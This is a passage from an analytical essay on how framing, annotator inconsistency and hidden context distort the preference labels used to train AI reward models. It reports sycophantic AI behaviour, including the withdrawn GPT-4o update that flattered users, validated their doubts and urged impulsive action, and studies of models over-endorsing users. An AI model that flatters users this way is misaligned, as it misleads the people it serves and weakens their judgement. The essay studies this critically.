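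The choice of method also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, and used each to select the best of several candidate responses. When people ranked the selected responses, the system based on rankings beat the original language model by 11.2 per cent, against 5.3 per cent for the system based on ratings. When people rated them, the system based on ratings was ahead, by 5 per cent to 4. The last difference is small, but it shows how a developer can make a system look better by testing it with the method that produced its training data.

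Where a response appears on the labelling screen could also affect whether annotators choose it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect would probably be weaker when one AI response is clearly better, since the stockings did not differ in quality. None of the four studies here measured how often annotators change their label when two responses swap sides. Wu randomised the sides in his own experiment, which stops position from favouring one response overall but doesn't show how many labels it changed. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for order effects but report no results from it.

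### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu tested for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an option presented as their choice is not the one they picked. He recruited 50 people online and showed each person 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. For each pair, participants chose the response they thought was better. On half of the trials, they then saw a new page with one response labeled as their choice and had to justify choosing it. On four of these trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

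Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent). In one case, the prompt was a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a response that explained the association with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information.

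The written reasons show that 91 per cent overstates how many people were blind to the change. In 69 trials (34.5 per cent), the reasons matched the response the participant had originally chosen. These people apparently remembered what they had liked, and either didn't look closely at the page or didn't bother to object. In 42 trials (21 per cent), the reasons drew on the swapped response, as in the Lucifer case. In another 71 (35.5 per cent), they were too vague to match to either response. Language models sorted the reasons, with some manual checks, so the exact split is uncertain. When asked afterwards, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any.

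Participants chose before the page misled them, and Wu never asked them to choose between the same two responses again, so even the 42 clearest cases don't show that a frame reversed anyone's preference. A normal labelling system would have recorded the original click, so the experiment doesn't show that 91 per cent of labels are wrong, or that any are. It suggests that many annotators are only weakly committed to their choices. This would matter to a developer who asks annotators to explain their labels and takes a fluent explanation as proof of a settled preference.

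Weakly held preferences may also be reasonable when little depends on the choice. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13 per cent of the swaps. In later work on their own moral and political attitudes, they detected between a third and a half. Annotators probably care about responses to a stranger's prompt about as much as they care about a stranger's face. Some of Wu's swaps may also have been hard to notice, because the selection rule excluded only pairs with almost identical texts.

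### Could inattention explain the results?

Boredom, haste or carelessness among annotators could explain much of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply, without presenting any supporting analysis, that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. They also argue that inconsistency depends on a prompt's content and framing, whereas carelessness would be random. But people are likely to be most careless with material they find trivial. One careless movement of the slider could produce a 10 or a 100 for "Hello", and 26 of the 44 exact repeats in PRISM with conflicting scores involved pleasantries or factual questions.

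PluriHarms also contains signs of annotator error. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, but 7.9 per cent of annotators' answers rated the less harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It seems more likely that this person misread the prompt or the scale than that the wording brought out different values. Errors like this could also account for many of the large gaps between supposedly equivalent prompts. They don't easily explain the 15-point drop in the average for the reactor prompts, since carelessness should affect both versions alike.

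Inattention could explain the vague justifications in Wu's data, and perhaps those based on the original choice, but people who quoted details from the swapped response must have read it. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 50. They may have made little effort, or many of the pairs may have been close calls. The dataset's creators had agreed with their annotators only about 63 per cent of the time.

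Careless answering doesn't explain the results of the game experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and removed those who failed comprehension and attention checks. Careless answers would have made the groups more alike, but the labels moved towards whichever number was on the screen. This is good evidence that context can shift labels systematically, but of the settings studied, the games are the least like an ordinary comparison of AI responses. For those comparisons, the studies show that labels are often inconsistent, but not how much of the inconsistency is due to framing.

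If the sceptic is right, the inconsistent labels are still no better as evidence of welfare, but the problem is easier to solve. A developer could pay for more time, shorten the sessions or collect more labels, and nobody would have to decide which of an annotator's considered answers reflects her preferences.

Developers could test fairly cheaply whether rewording an item causes more disagreement than repeating it does. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and rewording another 10 to 15 per cent. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The exact repeats would give the baseline that PluriHarms lacks.

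### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Another obvious remedy is to keep only the consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance for random sets of her ratings

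A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings of prompts picked at random. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, which is some evidence that they weren't rating at random. The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

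The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking their majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The detailed results list 17 flipped prompts but don't give the total used to calculate the percentage. Panels drawn only from the *less* consistent half also flipped 11 prompts. The paper does not report how many prompts would flip if a random half of the annotators were kept, so some of the 17 may be due to chance.

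More fundamentally, the ratio doesn't measure whether an annotator changed her mind about the same prompt. If five prompts on one theme range from fairly to extremely harmful, an annotator who rates them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has a variance of 200, while one who rates them all 100 has a variance of zero. The first annotator has made finer distinctions and may give exactly the same ratings next week, but she counts as less consistent under this ratio.

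The scale's upper limit could by itself produce the link between strictness and stability, because people who rate nearly every serious prompt at the top have high averages and little room to vary. Dividing by each annotator's own variance corrects for those who rate everything almost the same, including harmless prompts, but not for someone who gives 100 throughout the serious themes and low ratings elsewhere. Her ratio is close to zero because her ratings vary across the whole dataset but not within themes. Ghafouri and colleagues report no separate test that rules this out. Their conclusion that unstable judgements tend to be permissive may therefore partly reflect how strict annotators use the scale. A developer who filtered by this ratio would give stricter annotators more say over what counts as harmful, without having shown that their judgements are better.

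A better measure, based on exact repeats, would still miss annotators who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The second annotator could pass every consistency test while preferring praise for a failing business plan each time she sees the same pair of responses, in either order and under any instructions that use the word "helpful".

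## What a reward model learns when labels depend on the frame

Suppose the founder with the business plan could receive either response A, which reassures her, or response B, which tells her bluntly that the plan will lose money. A developer shows both responses to 100 annotators and asks which they would rather receive, and 80 choose A. When the developer asks the same annotators which response would help them more in a month's time, only 30 choose A, so at least 50 have switched. If the developer records each answer only as a preference between A and B, the reward model has to fit both sets of labels with a single score for each response.

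The scores then depend on how many labels come from each question. If a fraction w of them come from the first question, A's share of all the labels is

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

The Bradley-Terry model sets the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B), to the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's share.

| Labels from the first question | A's share of all labels | Gap between the scores |
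|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

The annotators' answers to each question are the same in every row. Yet A scores higher when more than 40 per cent of the labels come from the first question, and B when fewer do. The developer may never have chosen this proportion, which could result from hiring two suppliers who word their instructions differently or from redesigning the labelling screen halfway through.

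These two questions are about different things, but the calculation would be the same if two equivalent wordings had produced the same labels, because the dataset contains only the responses and the picks.

### Random error and a mixture of questions

With 100 labels, 70 of them from the first question, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.21 to 1.03. With 10,000 labels in the same proportion, it narrows to between 0.58 and 0.66. A second developer who also bought 10,000 labels but used the first question for only 30 per cent of them would get an interval from about −0.24 to −0.16. Both developers would have precise estimates but disagree about which response is better, and buying more labels in the same proportions would make each more certain without resolving the disagreement.

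Random mistakes are less harmful than a change of question. Suppose every annotator answers the first question but clicks on the wrong response one time in five. A's share falls from 80 per cent to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below one half, so a developer with enough labels will get the order right. Switching to the second question can reverse the order because it moves labels mostly towards B.

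### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general form of this problem. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion she applied and her momentary errors of judgement can all be hidden context. In the founder's case, the hidden context is the question the annotator answered.

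Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of response a in context z. In each context the annotator picks the response with the higher value, but the context varies from label to label, so response a beats response b with some probability p(a, b). The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The researchers prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda counts.

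With only two responses, the one that wins more labels scores higher, but adding a third can reverse that result. Suppose half the labels come from each question, so that A beats B 55 per cent of the time. Add response C, which is as blunt as B but gets the sums wrong. Under either question, 95 of 100 annotators prefer B to C. Asked which they would rather receive, 85 prefer A to C, but only 40 do when asked which would help more. A therefore beats C 62.5 per cent of the time. A's average over both rivals is 58.75 per cent, while B's is (45 + 95) / 2 = 70 per cent, so the reward model will score B above A even though most labels that compare the two directly favour A. With C in the dataset, A scores higher than B only if at least about 66 per cent of the labels come from the first question, compared with 40 per cent without C.

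The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win could mark C as better than B, which lowers B's average and leaves A's unchanged.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real datasets often contain one pair per prompt, and the model has to generalise from similar text, so the Borda count is an idealisation of what developers get.

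Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks responses by their average value across contexts if the context's effects on different responses are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Fleeting errors in judging each response might meet this condition. The founder's example doesn't meet it, because asking which response people would rather receive systematically favours reassuring responses.

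The researchers also used a real dataset, Anthropic's public collection of preference labels. Annotators had judged about half the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. They then gave all three models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

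| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with labels for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels rarely preferred the harmful response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the prompts. Here the developer knew which question each label answered and could have kept the two sets apart. If annotators had interpreted one instruction in two ways without saying so, the developer could not have separated their labels.

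### How often a response wins and how much better it is

Labels record which response an annotator picks, but not how much better it is. Suppose A is better for a person on 65 per cent of occasions, by 1 unit of welfare each time, and B is better on the rest. If B's advantage is also 1 unit, A is better on average by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 units. If B's advantage is 3 units, perhaps because it sometimes stops her from making a ruinous investment, A is worse on average by 1.05 − 0.65 = 0.40 units. Annotators who always picked the better response would give A 65 per cent of the labels in both cases.

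Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited labels. They also show that the Borda count depends on a response's percentile rank among the alternatives in each context, so it tends to underweight very large benefits and harms. In their example, a college admissions assistant learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. It learns to leave the grant out, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

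Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar objection to the Bradley-Terry model. Almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one. Both improvements win nearly 100 per cent of comparisons, so the model treats them as equally large.

They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get one response instead of another, and they collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators said this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the model trained on amounts was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on. The payments were also hypothetical, and naming a price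 is a different way of answering with its own context effects, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with gamblers showed.

Even with perfect measurements of strength, the founder would still have to average across the two questions by giving each a weight, and different weights could reverse the ranking.

### Corrupted labels and the usual accuracy check

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response annotators chose in pairs outside its training data. Wu tested whether this check reveals bad labels. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random fraction of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, then trained reward models on the result, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

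Wu had to swap 16.3 per cent of the labels to halve DeBERTa's margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one, and 32.6 per cent to halve Gemma's. Accuracy changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61 per cent with up to 30 per cent swapped and reached chance level at 50 per cent.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this pattern. If the founder's annotators answer only the first question and the developer swaps a random 22 per cent of their labels, A's share falls from 80 to about 67 per cent. The gap between the two responses' scores roughly halves, from 1.39 to about 0.7. A still scores higher, so the model's accuracy on this pair is unchanged. A smaller gap is the right result when labels become less reliable, but a developer who looks only at accuracy could miss the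 change.

Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses to 200 prompts. As the number of candidates grew, every model gave its own picks higher scores, even the one trained with half its labels swapped. But a model trained on the original labels scored the corrupted model's picks no higher than random ones. A developer who tracked only the corrupted model's scores would wrongly conclude that the responses were improving.

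Wu made all of these swaps himself, and none came from a frame or from his choice-blindness experiment. Random swaps move A's share towards 50 per cent, whereas a frame can move it past 50 per cent or increase A's lead. If every label came from the first question, the gap would be a healthy 1.39 and accuracy on new labels from that question would be high. Neither check would show that the same annotators expected B to help them more.

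In a variation closer to a framing effect, Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins instead of choosing pairs at random. DeBERTa then ranked 40 per cent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, about twice as many as after random swaps at the same rate. If frames mostly change labels on close calls, which seems likely, the damage could be greater than random swaps suggest. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, and there is no evidence that a real frame would do the same. His baseline also came from Anthropic's original labels, which may already contain framing effects.

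### "Best" and "worst" in reward models

Trained reward models can also be sensitive to framing in the prompts they score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (every word, word fragment and symbol it can process) as an answer. The test was then repeated with "worst" in place of "best".

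The models only partly treated the two questions as opposites. Some of the highest-scoring answers to one were among the lowest-scoring answers to the other, but many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. On average, the models distinguished more finely between positive words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and between negative words when it asked for the worst. The first pattern appeared in nine of the ten models, and the second in only five.

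Much of this is reasonable. A fragment of code is a bad answer to both questions, and "depends" is a cautious answer to either. The difference in sensitivity looks more like a framing effect, and Christian and colleagues compare it to the way people focus on an option's attractions when choosing a holiday and on its drawbacks when cancelling one. They suggest that asking annotators only for the better response may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. They did not test this, because they varied the wording of the prompt, not the instructions to annotators.

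### Adding the context to the model

A reward model can respond to "best" and "worst" because those words are part of its input. A developer could also add the annotator's question to the input and fit a separate score for each response under each question. In the founder's case, the gap would be +1.39 under the first question and −0.85 under the second. The model would then predict both sets of labels correctly, whatever the mixture. But the assistant still has to answer the founder, and the developer must decide which score to raise in training, or choose weights to average them.

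Other repairs deal with contexts such as the set of responses on offer. When annotators choose from more than two responses, developers commonly extend the Bradley-Terry formula by dividing e^r(A) by the sum of e^r for every option. This assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio of A's chance of being chosen to B's doesn't change when other options appear. Decoy effects and simple paraphrases both violate IIA. Suppose 65 per cent of annotators prefer A, which is reassuring, and 35 per cent prefer B, which is blunt. If the developer adds a paraphrase of A and A's supporters split evenly between the two versions, A gets 32.5 per cent of the choices and B still gets 35. Although no annotator has changed their mind about reassurance, the fitted gap between A and B falls from +0.62 to −0.07, so B now scores higher.

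*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal with real AI responses. The experiment paired answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually more concise, with answers from GPT-4, which were usually more informative, to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, the reward model correctly gave them higher scores. When each set contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues say the problem is not pronounced when developers fit a reward model to ordinary pairs. The founder's original example never has more than two responses, so the trouble there comes from pooling the questions.

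Context-dependent choice models drop the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by letting a response's score change with its rivals. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019), each rival raises or lowers a response's score by a fixed amount, and the total determines how likely people are to choose it. A decoy can then raise the score of the response that dominates it. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to extend this approach to options described by their features. It can also include the joint effect of several rivals, as when two extreme options together make a moderate one more attractive.

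Seshadri and colleagues prove that their model's parameters cannot be recovered from choices among sets of a single size, so a dataset of only pairs is not enough. Comparing A with B reveals only the difference between B's effect on A and A's effect on B. Raising both effects by the same amount would leave every choice between A and B unchanged, but could alter what people choose when C is also available. A developer would therefore need to collect choices from larger sets as well. Even then, neither model would help with the founder's two questions, because both questions offer the same options, A and B.

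Annotator-specific parameters address differences between people. Xu and colleagues describe a model in which people belong to types, and each type has its own reward function. This could separate annotators who usually like reassurance from those who usually like bluntness. But at least half of the founder's annotators change their answer with the question, so giving each of them a single set of scores would still mix answers to different questions. If a developer draws 70 per cent of such an annotator's labels from the first question, the gap between her scores will be ln(70/30), or +0.85. At 30 per cent, it will be −0.85.

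Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest distributional preference learning, a method that needs no record of the context. It estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context may be affecting the labels. To summarise this for a whole dataset, they calculate the share of variation in scores that the responses explain. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could use this measure to detect hidden context in a dataset, but not to identify its cause.

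The researchers then judged each response by the bottom end of its range, to penalise responses that look good in one context and terrible in another. With the better-performing version, the harmful response scored higher on 13.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary combined model. Agreement with the helpfulness labels was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

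This caution makes sense when one of the contexts concerns serious harm, but it is less clearly right for the founder. Suppose A is worth +1 under the first question and −1 under the second, B is worth the reverse, and a vague response is worth −0.2 under both. Judging by the worst case selects the vague response, even though A is better under the first question, B is better under the second, and both are better on average if the questions count equally. Preferring the vague response requires a view about how much risk to take with the founder's welfare, and nobody can infer that view from the labels.

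### Opposite preferences behind the same choices

A developer who wanted to avoid these decisions by excluding an annotator's mistaken choices from training would first have to identify the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish mistakes from preferences. Economists would call this an identification problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

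They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into choices. The planner includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose an annotator picks A over B. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She prefers A and always picks the response she prefers.
- She prefers B and always picks the response she likes less.

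Watching her make more choices won't help, because both explanations predict the same choice from every possible pair as long as her preferences in the second are exactly the reverse of those in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

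Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and merely acts as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proving it, that a realistic account is longer because it must specify when each bias operates and how strongly. Program length also depends on the programming language. An artificial language could make the realistic account the shortest, but designing that language would require already knowing the right account.

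Nobody seriously believes that an annotator always picks what she likes less. Observers reject that explanation because of what they already assume about people, not because of anything in her labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and regard them as indispensable. They hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, would suffice.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that nobody has a reason to prefer the left-hand side of a screen. The founder's case is harder because two explanations are plausible. The annotators may really want blunt advice, but choose praise under the first question because it is immediately comforting. Or they may really want reassurance, but choose the answer that sounds responsible under the second question. Both explanations predict 80 choices of A under the first question and 30 under the second. But the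 developer should train towards B if the annotators really want blunt advice, and towards A if they really want reassurance.

The developer could ask the annotators which of their answers was mistaken, but their replies would be more behaviour that the developer has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

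## Annotator, user and the user later on

The 100 annotators who compared responses for the founder had no savings in her business. Even if the developer could work out what each of them really wanted, it would still need a reason to treat their preferences as evidence about her welfare. Economists who study shoppers have less of this problem, because the person who picks the chocolate ice cream usually eats it. With preference labels, the person who chooses is usually not the person affected. Even when she is, she chooses before she knows how things will turn out.

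### Four standpoints on one answer

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. Response A says she has probably strained a muscle and should rest. Response B says she may have a blood clot and should have a doctor examine the leg today. The label marking which response is preferred could come from any of four standpoints.

An annotator judging for strangers sees the user's message among hundreds of others and picks the response that suits whoever might send it. He has the developer's guidelines to consult and loses nothing whichever response he picks. He may pick response B because he thinks an AI should never play down a symptom.

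An annotator can instead imagine being the user and ask what he would want to read if it were his leg. This is closer to a question about someone's own good, but he answers it from his own circumstances. He may live next to a clinic, while the user would lose a day's pay and need childcare to visit one.

The user at the moment of reading knows all that. She is also frightened, and response A offers relief. She asked because she can't judge which response is right.

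By the time the user knows the consequences, she has either wasted an afternoon on a strained muscle or found out that she had a clot. She doesn't have to guess any more, but she is judging a decision she no longer faces.

Sometimes the preferences belong to none of these people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model reads a profile of a person and predicts which response that person would prefer. The paper proposes a way to decide which predictions to replace with human labels, and reports that replacing 20 per cent recovers 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by training on predictions alone. But the preferences in these training experiments were themselves synthetic, so even the "true" labels did not come from real people. The "welfare" that the method maximises also measures how accurately the labels represent each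 profile's preferences, not whether satisfying those preferences would benefit anyone.

### Choosing in order to teach the AI

An annotator usually knows that his labels will train an AI, and this knowledge can change what he chooses. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. The researchers ran five experiments in which participants responded to proposals from people or from an AI, and told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants playing for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university.

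People who thought they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit from the training. A responder can only teach fairness by rejecting unfair offers, and she loses money each time she does. Her choices are therefore some evidence of how she wants the AI to behave, but a poor guide to which offers she would accept if she weren't training it.

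The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI before kept their altered behaviour, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become a habit. A developer who wants an annotator's ordinary preferences may therefore not get them just by announcing that the next batch of labels won't be used for training.

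In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, either their own or other people's. Someone who expected to make the proposals could accept low offers to earn money now and to teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train AI. This follows only if a deliberating person would try to maximise her earnings, but someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI should learn to refuse unfair treatment.

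These results bear on the annotator who picks B because he thinks AI systems should be cautious about symptoms. The comparison is limited, since nobody in the experiments compared written responses, and paying to reject an offer is unlike clicking on one of two answers. But the annotator's choice is something like a vote on how an assistant should behave. It may well serve the woman with the sore calf, perhaps better than her own frightened choice would, but it is not a report of what either of them prefers.

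### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Someone who labels in order to teach must also form a view of the pupil. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that annotators' preferences depend on how capable they think the AI is. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a position from which the AI will either win (+1) or lose (−1). If the AI will lose with probability q, the risky action is worth

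(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

Two annotators who want the same outcome and disagree only about the AI can prefer different actions. One who puts q at 0.2 values the risky action at 0.6 and prefers it, while one who puts q at 0.7 values it at −0.4 and prefers the safe action.

To find out whether real annotators behave this way, the researchers asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove the same route legally, once quickly and once more cautiously. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

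People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that in random pairs of one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the other would. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues counted only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, so the result may not hold for the hesitant answers that datasets also include.

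A crash video could also make people more nervous about driving in general. The researchers asked participants what skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as expressing less confidence in the car's safety. This suggests their beliefs about the car changed, but it doesn't rule out a general increase in caution.

Dandekar and colleagues say that whether the video is a mere frame depends on whether the clips represent how the AI actually behaves. A representative video gives annotators information they need, while a selection of the best or worst moments manipulates them. Accurate beliefs about the AI are not always best for training. In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, the researchers generated labels from different assumptions about how often the AI moved at random. When the AI moved at random half the time, labels based on the correct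 assumption led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on an assumption of perfect play. But when it moved at random one time in ten, assuming perfect play gave a better return, 3.11 against 1.47 for the correct assumption.

The sore calf example raises the same difficulty. An annotator who thinks the assistant can't tell a strain from a clot may want to train it to send everyone to a doctor. Another, who expects it to become good at diagnosis, may prefer response A when the description sounds like a strain. Their labels would then conflict even if both cared equally about patients. The woman is concerned more narrowly with whether this answer is right about her leg.

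### What readers like

Asking annotators to imagine being the user should bring their labels closer to the user's view. The nearest test of this comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI responses endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts to a Reddit forum where other members had agreed that the writer was wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

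The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that endorsed or criticised the writer's conduct. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight turns with a model that took their side or didn't. The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

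| Effect of an endorsing reply on | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who imagined a conflict and people who had lived through one both rated endorsing replies higher. An annotator who puts himself in the user's place may therefore adopt her liking for flattery along with her point of view. The effects look smaller for real conflicts, but this doesn't show that imagination exaggerates them, because other people had judged the writer clearly at fault in the invented cases, whereas the real ones were ambiguous. The format also differed, with an eight-turn chat in one experiment and a single message in the other. None of the experiments showed the same responses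 to both an annotator and the user who had asked for them, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. An annotator who compared an endorsing reply with a critical one might notice that the endorsing one ignored the other person in the quarrel. In these experiments, the endorsing replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view.

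When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read endorsement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint that they told the critical chat model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference could be due to harsh replies that pressured people into apologising. There was no neutral condition to compare against; the researchers tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as approval. They measured intentions right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether the people who made amends were happier a month later. An apology may also do more for the other person than for the one who makes it. The experiments show that replies readers rate highly can change their judgement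 in ways they might not welcome, but not that those replies leave them worse off.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when a developer gives more weight to what users prefer at the moment of reading. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

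OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several weighted reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under a response, and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI's early assessment is that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

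Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some of OpenAI's own expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and if the testers had been objecting to a harmless change of tone, we would probably praise the company for listening to its customers. The case therefore doesn't show that users are bad judges and experts are good ones, but it does count against using users' own ratings as a remedy for the distance between annotators and users. That remedy is a natural one, because a thumbs-up comes from the user herself, about an answer to her own question, with no guidelines telling her what to value. If the woman with the sore calf presses thumbs-up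 on response A, she is sincerely reporting relief, but she does so before anyone has looked at her leg and can tell her whether the relief is justified.

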